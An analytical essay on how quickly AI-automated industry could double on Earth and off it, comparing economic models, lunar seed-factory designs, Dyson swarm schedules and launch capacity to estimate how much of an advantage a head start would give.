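To reach the mix of industries that grows fastest, the United States would have to raise machinery from about 1% of its output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Robots and data centres together would need less than 2%.

Binder modelled the change with a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would bid against each other for machine tools and builders, the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories than before.

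The slow first doubling gives rivals several years in which a boom is visible but the leader has not yet pulled far ahead. It doesn't reduce the eventual advantage, because it delays both sides equally. An industry that starts from a seed can avoid the slow phase on site, because its designers can choose the best mix before launch.

### Which industries set the pace

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment must run to produce enough of its own product to replace that equipment, counting everything its suppliers use. No economy can grow faster than one divided by its longest payback time. In the steel-and-machines example, making an extra machine a year requires half a machine in machine-building and half a machine in steelmaking, so the payback time for machines is one year and growth cannot exceed 100%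 a year.

These payback times assume robot labour, plants running day and night, and no equipment that exists only for human staff.

| Industry | Today's energy sources | All-electric, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

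With today's energy sources, no industry limits growth much more than the others, and the whole economy doubles in about seven months. This is much longer than any payback time in the column because each payback time excludes the need to expand every other kind of equipment. On solar power the economy takes 17 months to double, and electricity accounts for most of the delay. Faster steelmaking or cheaper robots would barely help without a power system that could be reproduced more quickly.

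Binder therefore designs a solar panel on paper, with help from an AI model. Ordinary panels last about 25 years, and much of their mass is needed to make them durable. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help produce more panels. His is a thin plastic film that lasts one year and lies directly on the ground. He estimates that the power system could double in about 16 days, including batteries, a 1,000-kilometre power line, the factories that make all of this and the time to build them. Other versions of the system would double in 9 to 23 days.

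These figures reflect only the limit set by energy. The design also uses layered perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet makes at scale. Binder accepts that vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does. His result removes one reason to think doubling in weeks is impossible, but it is weak evidence that a whole economy could double that fast.

### Three stages

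Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar one-year figure with simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They divide the growth of automated industry into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers through phones, cameras and other sensors. They expect this to make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and they expect people leaving office jobs to double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives about a tenfold gain in output. Wage data and studies of firms give some support for the separate numbers, but multiplying them probably counts some gains twice, since the best firms do better partly because they have the best workers. If only the leader had such a gain, it would equal more than three doublings of output, half of what a 99% share requires. But a rival with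 comparable AI could copy it quickly, because doing so requires hardly any new equipment.

In the second stage, robots run factories by themselves. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which implies a doubling time of two years. The paper shortens this to a year or less, arguing that AI would manage the plants better. It also calculates that a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself in five months, but raises this to about a year because the robots would need new factories too. The appendix gives a less confident estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

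The agreement with Binder is not independent confirmation, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the method based on factory output, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series.

For the last stage, the paper envisions machines far smaller than today's, because small things can take in material faster relative to their weight. With no industrial data for this stage, it argues from organisms. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the paper suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. But a fly gets its food from other living things and never has to refine metal or make a computer chip. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances. The comparison with animals shows that physics permits complicated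 things to copy themselves quickly, but it gives little idea of how fast machines could copy a whole industry.

The paper projects that growth will speed up between the second and third stages as robots get easier to make. It estimates from past falls in manufacturing costs that the number of robots must double one to five times for the growth rate to double. If this trend continued up to the largest robot population the Earth could power, the doubling time would fall to a few days at the slow end of that range. At the fast end it would fall to less than a second, so the trend must break before that point.

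Even a modest speed-up would make a head start more valuable if the leader could keep its improvements to itself. Suppose industry doubles every year at first and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The leader then completes nine doublings in five and a quarter years. A laggard that starts a year later and has to learn everything for itself completes five and a half by then, leaving the leader with 92% of their combined industry. If the laggard can copy each improvement as it appears, it stays one doubling behind and the leader has 67%.

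### Objections

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to annual growth at best. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade, but objects that it essentially assumed AI would not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. He argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. Whether it will happen is the main disagreement, and input-output tables cannot settle it because they don't show what AI will be able to do.

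History gives some support to the sceptics. One of them argued in *The Great Inflection*, a debate on AI and growth in the magazine Asterisk, that American growth stayed near 2% a year while electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed the material world. But none of those technologies could replace workers altogether, so their record is a poor guide to the effects of one that could.

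The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives more theoretical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Ideas are getting harder to find, with American research productivity halving every 13 years. Models of explosive growth also tend to assume that doubling all the capital doubles output, and if the return is even slightly lower, growth eventually fades. Binder answers the first point by saying that his economy needs no new ideas, since it only builds more of what already exists. That is a good answer for his one-year figure, but not for Davidson and Hadshar's last stage, which depends on large improvements in technology.

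Binder's method assumes there are no diminishing returns, which is the point in dispute, because an input-output table gives each industry the same inputs per unit of output at any scale. That is reasonable as long as the second factory has the same ore, energy and land as the first. To test the effect of worse ore, Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this lowers the growth rate only from about 79% to 77% a year, a much smaller drop than more expensive oil and gas causes.

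The Foundation for American Innovation also asks who would buy the output. If owners spent all their income on more factories, production would far exceed consumption and profits would collapse. Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting so that competitors do not overtake them. This is convincing for governments in an arms race, which do not need consumers to buy their weapons, but less so for a company whose shareholders want a return.

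Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers who had lost their other jobs could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. That is just over four doublings, while reaching a 99% share takes nearly seven. He also assumes many spare workers near the machines, and a factory on the Moon would have none.

Binder treats regulation and slow adoption as delays. He argues that some country would allow the robots, since any that banned them would watch its neighbours get rich, and that a few years' wait hardly matters when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He may be right that automated industry will eventually grow this fast, but delays can decide a race if they differ between countries. If industry doubles every year and one country approves it seven years before another,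 the first country's industry will have grown 128-fold before the second's starts, which is enough of a lead to win.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection seems correct, because Binder's tables make a doubling time of one or two years credible once machines can do all the work, but the probability that machines will reach that point has to be estimated from other evidence.

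### Robots in 2026

General-purpose robots are still far from meeting the premise, since none comes close to being able to build and repair a steelworks. In August 2026, Binder reported that they could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Language models could also run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. These are advances on industrial arms, which have been strong and precise for half a century but have needed people to program every movement.

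Binder thinks robot bodies are nearly good enough already and that the main obstacle is controlling them. He points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. A sufficiently capable AI could presumably do the same. He says current AI is not close to doing everything a person can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

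The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. But in May 2026, Binder's series put the usual cost of a humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because manufacturers made few of them and did much of the engineering to order. His $30,000 robot would need production on the scale of the car industry. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total.

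### What the range means for a head start

The published estimates range from about three years to a few weeks. The table applies the share formula from the growth models to that range, assuming equal seeds and equal technology.

| Doubling time | Basis | 6-month head start | 2-year head start | 5-year head start | Head start for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2017 methods, today's hours, delays and consumption | 53% | 61% | 76% | 20 years |
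| 2 years | 2017 methods, day and night, delays and consumption | 54% | 67% | 85% | 13 years |
| 1 year | Binder's headline figure | 59% | 80% | 97% | 6.6 years |
| 7 months | No equipment for human staff, no delays | 64% | 92% | 99.7% | 3.9 years |
| 3 weeks | Redesigned solar power, or analogy with animals | 99.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 20 weeks |

A lead of a few months is decisive only in the bottom row, which is based on a power system nobody has built and on the breeding rates of animals. In the rows based on industrial data, the leader needs a head start of four to twenty years. Binder remarks that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. That would be a frightening military advantage, but the laggard would still have a fifth of total production.

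All these doubling times describe industry on Earth. Input-output tables record only what businesses pay for, so they leave out free inputs. Furnaces take oxygen from the air, and power stations and data centres release their heat into air or water. On the Moon, a factory would need equipment to supply oxygen and remove heat. Suppose that every steelmaking machine in the two-industry example needed a second machine to do this. A third of the machines would then make steel, a third would support the steelmaking, and a third would build new machines. In a year, 100 machines would build 67 more, and the doubling time would rise from 12 months to 16.

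Other conditions would be better than on Earth. A solar collector in constant sunlight needs no batteries, and builders don't have to wait for planning permission where there are no neighbours. The tables therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the doubling time in space.

Industrial statistics also come from a complete economy, in which every industry can buy from hundreds of others and most plants are large. In Binder's design for fast growth, a single aluminium smelting cell weighs about 200 tonnes with its foundation, twice as much as the whole 100-tonne seed. An industry that began with such a seed would have to smelt metal in much smaller equipment, and national accounts don't show how quickly such equipment could reproduce itself.

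## What engineering studies say about building industry off Earth

Engineers have been designing seed factories for the Moon since at least 1980. Every doubling time in their work is an assumption or a calculation. The designs are still useful because they show which parts of an industry are hardest to make from local material, and those parts largely determine how long doubling can continue.

### A 100-tonne factory

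NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) presents a summer study's plan for a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne seed, unpack itself and build copies of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how it would work. Five robots melt soil with focused sunlight and cast it into slabs for a floor 120 metres across. Other robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor. Chemical plants dissolve the soil in acid to separate its elements, furnaces and lasers shape the parts, and mobile robots assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the factory makes 100 tonnes of its own components every year.

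The team chose the seed's mass of 100 tonnes and its replication time of one year as inputs to the design. They chose 100 tonnes because it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, because some of the equipment would not work at a much smaller size, and because a former head of NASA had already used the figure in public. They chose one year for similar reasons, then checked that machines of about the right size could process enough soil. The check was loose, since their estimate of the seed's power needs runs from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7, and Freitas and Zachary call the numbers for individual components crude.

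Their projections also assume faster growth than one copy per factory per year. On that simple rule, a seed that spent its first year unpacking would have become 512 factories by the end of year ten, with an output of about 51,000 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary give a million tonnes, and more than 4 billion after 18 years. They get there by having every existing factory work on the next copy, so that *N* factories finish a new one in 1/*N* of a year. The time to reach *N* factories is then

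1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years

This makes the industry grow about 2.7-fold every year, so it doubles in a little over eight months. After 18 years, its output is about 300 times what simple doubling would give. The assumption is generous because it requires thousands of factories to share one job without interfering with each other.

Earlier studies of industry in space had aimed for only 90 to 96% closure, with Earth supplying "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed for full closure of materials, parts and energy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the team redesigned the factory to avoid exotic elements and gave it a chip plant that weighed 7 tonnes and drew about 20 kilowatts. That estimate now looks very optimistic, since one of ASML's most advanced machines for printing circuits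 weighs more than the entire seed. Cruder chips could be enough for the factory, but its robots need more computing the less help they get from people.

### Starting with less than a factory

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting industry on the Moon with a 7.7-tonne shipment that can't copy itself, rather than a complete factory. The shipment contains small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three human-shaped robots that people on Earth control by radio. This equipment uses poor alloys to build a cruder second generation, in which each machine is 2.5 times as heavy as the imported one it replaces. Later generations improve, and Earth keeps sending electronics until they can be made on the Moon. The target is to make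 90% of electronics there by generation three, 95% by generation four, 99% by generation five and everything by generation six.

The model has two versions on the same timetable, with two years per generation. If the machines work at half capacity, the programme needs 12 tonnes landed from Earth and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. At full capacity, it needs 41 tonnes and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. That is an industry about 250 times as large for 29 more tonnes of imports. If two countries landed on the same day and differed only in this choice, the one running at full capacity would end the start-up phase with 99.6% of their combined industry.

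The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Growth over the whole programme falls by more than a factor of ten if the equipment has sunlight for 40% of each lunar month, as near the equator, instead of 70%, as on a well-lit polar ridge. If the robots work at a third of the assumed speed, either the landed mass doubles to about 83 tonnes or every generation takes longer. The model also assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers produced 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds a generation could take ten years.

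Printing speed limits how fast the equipment can replace its own mass. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs nearly six months to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues give three months, apparently by mistake. They suggest printing moulds and then casting most parts in aluminium or iron, which should be several times faster.

Once the industry makes everything itself, they expect it to triple in size every year, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Its energy use would pass that of the United States after 11 years. They warn that whichever nation controls such an industry first "will have a perpetual lead in industrial power" over any that starts later. This lead is the constant ratio in the exponential model, and the same exceptions apply.

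The plan's low price covers only launch, not the cost of developing the machines or paying a growing staff on Earth to operate them. The plan also relies on a forecast that robots could learn the way a mouse does by 2030 and reason like people by 2050. Operators on Earth can control machines on the Moon by radio, since a signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go there and back, but the delay would be far too long in the asteroid belt.

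A 2004 study described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* proposed starting even smaller, with two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels weighing five to ten tonnes altogether. People on Earth would use these to build a factory of about a square kilometre. According to the study's final report, the plan depended on whether other technologies arrived over the next 10 to 40 years.

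### Designing around what the Moon lacks

Full closure requires a factory to make all its own parts and all the tools that make them. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls this requirement the most critical issue in self-replication. Each new tool has its own parts, which may need further tools. If making each part requires, on average, at least one new kind of part, the list of parts never ends. A designer can shorten the list by using fewer materials and simpler components, with some loss of performance.

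Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, takes this approach furthest in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*. He wants a "universal constructor", a general-purpose factory that can copy itself as well as make other products. He would replace computer chips with vacuum tubes made of nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy. He would also replace rare-earth magnets with electromagnets that have silicon-steel cores, and most plastics with silicone. Some of the metals would have to come from asteroid fragments buried under the lunar surface.

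By 2017 his group had built electric motors with some printed parts, and a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a desktop rover around obstacles. They had not printed any electronics. He estimated that a working prototype was six years away. He expected about a million machines six years after the first complete one was on the Moon. This assumes that each machine makes two more every six months, a doubling time of under four months. He does not calculate how long a machine would take to build.

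Vacuum tubes would solve the problem of making electronics from lunar material, but the case for very fast growth rests on AI that can replace skilled workers, and that AI now runs on the most complicated chips in the world. A factory that made tubes could still take its instructions from computers on Earth, but it would then depend on whoever controlled those computers and the radio link.

Scarce elements are a similar problem, and Freitas and Zachary have a formula for it. If an element makes up a share *O* of the finished machines and a share *I* of the soil, and the plant recovers a share *E* of what it digs up, then each kilogram of machinery needs

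R = O / (E × I) kilograms of soil

Suppose 1% of the machinery is copper. Copper is about one part in 100,000 of lunar soil, so if the plant recovers half of it, each kilogram of machinery takes 2,000 kilograms of soil. The equipment in Metzger and colleagues' first shipment digs only about 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of parts. A factory that used copper wire would devote most of its effort to digging, so Ellery uses nickel and other alloys as conductors. The element that requires the most soil per kilogram of machinery determines how much the whole factory must dig, so one badly chosen alloy could slow all production.

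### What happens at 95% closure

In Metzger and colleagues' first shipment, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the 7.7 tonnes, or 5%. An industry that made everything except its electronics would therefore have about 95% closure by mass. Suppose it starts at 100 tonnes, could double every year, and can import at most 1,000 tonnes a year from Earth.

| Start of year | Size with unlimited imports (tonnes) | Imports needed that year (tonnes) | Size with imports capped (tonnes) |
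|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 25,600 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,560 | 45,600 |
| 15 | 1.6 million | 82,000 | 145,600 |
| 20 | 52 million | 2.6 million | 245,600 |

The cap of 1,000 tonnes of imported electronics a year makes no difference for the first eight years. From the ninth year on, the industry can add only 20,000 tonnes of machinery a year, because the imported electronics are not enough for more. By year 20, the industry is about 1/200 the size it would have been with unlimited imports.

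The import cap also reduces the advantage of a head start. A competitor that starts seven years later with the same design and import limit has 105,600 tonnes at the start of the leader's year 20. The leader then has 70% of their combined tonnage, compared with over 99% if doubling had continued uninterrupted. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, an industry stops growing at 200,000 tonnes because all its imports go to replacements. Both industries approach that size, so the leader's advantage eventually disappears.

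An industry with closure *c* that imports *M* tonnes a year can build at most *M*/(1 − *c*) tonnes of new machinery a year. Even if it imported only one part in ten thousand, perhaps just the chips, it would reach its limit after about 17 doublings, but growing to the scale of the asteroid belt takes 54. An actor that wants most of the belt therefore needs either full closure or imports from Earth that also keep doubling. Automated industry on Earth might build enough rockets to sustain that for a while, but it could hardly do so for another 37 doublings.

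Closure therefore matters more to the outcome than the size of the seed or the date of landing. The leader can't decisively win a race between two rivals with 95% closure. But if one of them learns to make its own chips in space, it can keep doubling while the other adds a fixed amount each year, and it may not matter which landed first.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give the best-known schedule for building a Dyson swarm. They wanted to know whether a civilisation like ours could send probes to other galaxies, which would require a large share of the Sun's output. They assume that construction is fully automated and uses material from Mercury, which they chose because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal.

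Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power mines and electric launchers that throw rock into space. Factories turn the rock into solar collectors, made of thin reflectors and generators, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury. The added energy is used to mine and launch more rock, so the next batch of collectors is larger. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm of collectors delivers a third of the sunlight it catches as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that it takes five years to turn lifted material into a working collector in orbit.

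These assumptions imply a doubling time, which can be worked out for one square metre of collector.

- Near Mercury's orbit, it catches about 9,200 watts, of which about 300 go into lifting rock.
- Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the collector lifts roughly 1,070 kilograms a year, and half of that is usable.
- The planned swarm weighs 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so this is enough for about 136 square metres of new collector a year.

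A square metre that supplies 136 more each year would double the swarm in days if the new collectors started work at once. The five-year delay is what slows it down. New collectors today come from rock that the much smaller swarm of five years ago lifted, so the steady growth rate *g* satisfies

g = 136 × e^(−5g)

The solution is close to 1, which gives a doubling time of about eight months. In his replies to commenters, Stone mistakenly treated the five-year building time as the doubling time, which makes the schedule look far more cautious than it is. The delay still matters a great deal, because if building a collector took one year instead of five, the doubling time would fall to a little over two months.

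On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass is removed in the last four years. At eight months per doubling, those four years include six doublings, during which the project uses about 98% of its total material.

### What a head start is worth in this model

Stone built a version of the same model and used it to quantify the first mover's advantage. He did not publish the model, so the best check on his results is the growth formula.

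In his comparison, after about 36 years, when construction is nearly complete, a leader with a small head start has about five times as much energy as its rival. A fivefold lead is 2.3 doublings, which take about 19 months at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace, and it gives the leader 83% of the energy the two collect. At the same pace, a 99% share would take a head start of nearly four and a half years.

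He also calculated how much a rival would have to spend to catch up early on. The leader's collector area is about 80 times its original size four years after the feedback begins, and about 150 times after five, so a rival that wanted to match a $500 million project four years later would have to spend $40 billion. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling every seven and a half months, which agrees with the calculation above. Growth is much slower in the following year, when doubling takes about 13 months. A model with a building delay behaves this way early on because new collectors arrive in waves before growth becomes smooth. The figure of 80 is therefore about right for a lag of four years, but it can't be extended to other dates by assuming a constant rate.

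Stone writes that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but this number is wrong, and the error makes his case look weaker than it is. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 19 billion times what humanity uses, or about 6 billion times after Armstrong and Sandberg's conversion losses. It is also about 2 million times the sunlight that strikes the Earth. His related claim, that an actor with 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way through construction, is about right, because the remaining factor of 1,000 takes ten doublings, or less than seven years.

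When a commenter asked where his own estimate of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm came from, he acknowledged that it was subjective. Kokotajlo pointed out that a million-tonne colony that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, but added that this ignored constraints such as getting rid of heat.

### Waste heat

Heat is a serious objection to the 31-year schedule. Nearly all the power sent to Mercury ends up as heat or as the energy of departing rock, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it from its surface. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's entire output arrived at Mercury as heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it all away. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000.

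Keeping Mercury's surface cool enough for machines to survive limits the power engineers can use, which sets a minimum time for taking the planet apart. The post assumes, more generously than Armstrong and Sandberg, that each unit of energy used to lift material produces only one unit of waste heat. On that assumption, the work would take at least 53 years at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 and almost 14,000 years at 1,000. The planet would reach its maximum safe temperature about two decades into the schedule, and doubling would stop then.

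This argument is convincing about Mercury but doesn't rule out a fast swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg use collectors that weigh as much per square metre as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but they say a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame would probably do. Collectors a hundred times lighter would need only 1% of Mercury and about a sixtieth of the energy. At 2,000 kelvin, the minimum time would then be 14 years.

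The material could also come from asteroids, which Stone prefers. They are small and scattered, so they lose heat easily, but sunlight in the belt is about fifty times weaker than near Mercury. Stone says asteroids contain more than enough material. With half the belt usable and the swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, this is true only if collectors weigh less than about 29 grams per square metre, about 1/140 of Armstrong and Sandberg's figure.

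On the Moon, heat is easier to manage. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so NASA's 1.7-megawatt seed factory would need roughly 3,700 square metres of radiator, a third of its floor area. Building the radiators takes resources, as in the earlier steelmaking example, but they grow with the factory and don't prevent it from doubling.

Heat limits industrial growth separately in each place, which helps a competitor that is behind. When the leader's mines on Mercury are as hot as they can safely get, a rival in the asteroid belt can still be doubling its industry.

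### Repair, distance and launch windows

The table compares the designs and gives the head start that each doubling time would require for a 99% share.

| Design | Starting point | Doubling time | Basis | Head start for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | 100 tonnes | 8 to 12 months | The team's choice of a one-year replication time | 4.6 to 6.6 years |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes landed | 7.6 months after full closure | Extrapolation from a model with fast printers | 4.2 years |
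| Ellery | One machine | 3.8 months | Assumption of two copies every six months | 2.1 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 1 square kilometre of panels | About 8 months | Energy for lifting rock and a five-year building delay | 4.4 years |

Two of the four designs assume their replication times, and the other two leave out factors that could easily double theirs, so the similar results don't mean engineers have converged on eight months. Binder's figure of about a year for industry on Earth is based on better data and starts from a complete economy.

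Repair is one of the things these estimates leave out. A factory that could build its own mass in a year but loses a tenth of its machinery to wear each year takes 13 months to double. If it loses half, it takes 20. On Earth, technicians keep such losses low and can usually get spare parts within days. A lunar factory has to withstand abrasive dust, radiation and large temperature swings, with only the repairs its robots can make. A seed factory is also so small that it has only one or two machines for each job. If its only chip plant failed in the first year, the whole industry would have to wait for a replacement from Earth.

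Distance makes such waits longer. The Moon is a few days away, but a trip to the asteroid belt takes a year or more, and NASA's MESSENGER probe, launched in 2004, took more than six and a half years to enter orbit around Mercury. Travel slows doubling only when new factories must travel before they start work. If each factory makes one copy a year and every copy then flies for two years to another asteroid, the doubling time rises from 12 months to 22. Factories on a large body can avoid this delay for many doublings because their copies can work nearby. Ceres alone has more than a third of the belt's mass, enough for over 50 doublings from a 100-tonne seed.

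The planets' positions also restrict departure dates, so a trivial delay can put a rival one or two doublings behind. Economical routes to Ceres open about every 15 months, to Mars every 26 and to Mercury every four. A rival ready to leave for Ceres a week after the leader might have to wait 15 months, by which time an industry that doubles every eight months would have almost quadrupled. A rival that could afford a faster, less efficient rocket could leave sooner and lose less time.

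### What engineers have demonstrated

Demonstrations have covered only the beginning of this chain. Metzger and colleagues report that small chemical plants, tested in 2008 and 2010 on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, extracted oxygen from volcanic soil similar to the Moon's by heating it with hydrogen or carbon. When they wrote, NASA had field-tested only basic oxygen production. Between 2021 and 2023, the MOXIE instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the thin carbon dioxide atmosphere of Mars. Solar cells are closer to what a growing industry needs, and the American rocket company Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made them from simulated lunar soil.

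Water has been harder to reach. Ellery expected NASA's Resource Prospector mission to show how to extract it from lunar soil, but NASA cancelled the mission in 2018. In March 2025 a commercial lander carried a NASA drill to the lunar south pole region but came to rest on its side. The drill moved as designed but could not dig for ice.

For comparison, the 1980 seed has to make more than 11 kilograms of finished parts every hour for a year, including motors and chips, and then assemble them into a working factory. None of these tests made a part that went into another machine. Extraction is also probably the easier half of the problem, since astronauts and rockets need oxygen and customers will therefore pay to develop it. Bearings and motor windings made on the Moon will have few customers until a large industry exists there.

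Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* summarises a field guide from LunA-10, a lunar infrastructure study run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The guide places 2025 to 2030 in an "Exploration Age" of one-of-a-kind, government-backed missions with little shared infrastructure. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) makes a strong case for starting at once, but still projects that establishing a self-supporting industry will take several decades. Very capable AI could shorten that by designing and testing machines much faster, though progress would still be limited by how long it takes for materials to wear out, rockets to arrive and prototypes to fail.

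### Advantages of being there already

The long start-up phase gives the leader an advantage that the growth formulas leave out. Even if nobody delayed using self-replicating machines, as Kokotajlo expects, and every actor got the necessary AI on the same day, one could already have mines, power stations and launch pads on the Moon while the others had nothing there. If the leader had 10,000 tonnes of useful equipment there and a rival landed a 100-tonne seed, the leader would start with 100 times as much, which is equivalent to a head start of 6.6 doublings. It could have built up that equipment slowly over the previous 20 years, with ordinary machines and human operators.

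Old equipment would only partly count toward the leader's starting size, because it would have been built for other purposes, such as supplying water to astronauts, and the new industry might need quite different machines. Metzger and colleagues assume that most equipment is retired after each generation. But a power station that can't copy itself can still run a self-replicating factory, and reusing old metal reduces the need for mining. If only a tenth of the 10,000 tonnes proved useful, the leader would begin ten times as large as its rival, with 91% of the total.

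Material already in space also takes much less energy to move. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Moon's gravity takes about 2.8 million joules, compared with 63 million for the Earth's, and the Moon has no atmosphere to cause drag. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the lunar industry builds six ships, fuels them with about 1,400 tonnes of propellant from lunar ice and sends 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt. The propellant is less than 3% of the fluids the industry has produced by then. A newcomer to the belt would have to launch all of its equipment and its first load of propellant from Earth. Expanding to a second body could therefore cost the leader less than reaching a first one would cost the newcomer.

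Experience on site is harder to measure. Early operators would learn which alloys crack in the cold, how to keep dust out of bearings, and where the ice is. Spies could copy designs and data, but a rival would struggle to reproduce what the operators had learned from years of unrecorded failures. A modest gain from experience could have a large effect. If two operators start at the same size, and the leader doubles every 0.9 years while its rival doubles every year, the leader will be 42 times as large after 54 of its own doublings. But it would have to keep its methods secret for almost 50 years, which is not plausible. Experience is therefore probably worth a few doublings at most, early on, while the few good orbits and polar sites are still free.

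Existing machinery seems the strongest of these advantages, since a rival can't steal it by copying files and an industry already running doesn't have to repeat the start-up phase. A rival would have to land thousands of tonnes of its own machinery to offset this advantage, and whether it could depends on who has the rockets.

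## What present launch and military systems show about shutting rivals out

### Who has the rockets

In 2025, SpaceX made 170 attempts to reach orbit, about 52% of the world's launches, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). It also carried more than 80% of the world's cargo mass to orbit that year, according to Pethokoukis's *SpaceX and the economics of space* (2026).

The figures for 2026 are similar but less consistent. SpaceX reported 113 launches and 1,517 tonnes of cargo in its third-quarter results, according to a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026). Another iXBT article, *«Аномалия в матрице»* (2026), credits the company with nearly 2,000 of the world's 2,400 tonnes by mid-October. The two tonnages can hardly both be right, since SpaceX would have had to launch almost 500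 tonnes in two weeks. But if everyone else launched about 400 tonnes, SpaceX's share is close to 80% on either figure.

China is clearly second to the United States in orbital launches. In September and October 2026, American companies made 24 of the world's 47 launches and China made 15, according to the monthly counts in *Россия заняла третье место по числу космических запусков в сентябре* (2026) and *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (2026). There were 252 launches worldwide in the first ten months of 2026, as many as in the same months of 2025, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew less often towards the end of the 2026 period.

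With an 80% share, SpaceX lifts four times as much as everyone else combined. If each side sent seeds in proportion to what it can lift, that would equal a head start of two doublings, which is useful but far from decisive. It also wouldn't keep anyone out. Landing a tonne on the Moon takes roughly six tonnes in low Earth orbit, most of it propellant, so a 100-tonne seed needs about 600 tonnes in orbit. At this year's pace, SpaceX could lift that in under four months, and the rest of the world together could do it in about 14 months. Landing 10,000 tonnes of equipment at that pace would take SpaceX 30 years.

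Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, could change these numbers. It first reached orbit in September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, and released 26 Starlink satellites. In a November podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss why Starship could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity. If other countries kept lifting about 500 tonnes a year, a 99% share would require the United States to lift 49,500 tonnes a year, or about 500 Starship flights of 100 tonnes each, which is far more than Starship has achieved so far. If the other countries increased their capacity tenfold, the same 500 flights would give the United States 91%.

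If all sides had equally good factories, a leader with 99% of launch capacity would get 99% of the solar system, even if its rivals landed their first seeds on the same day it did.

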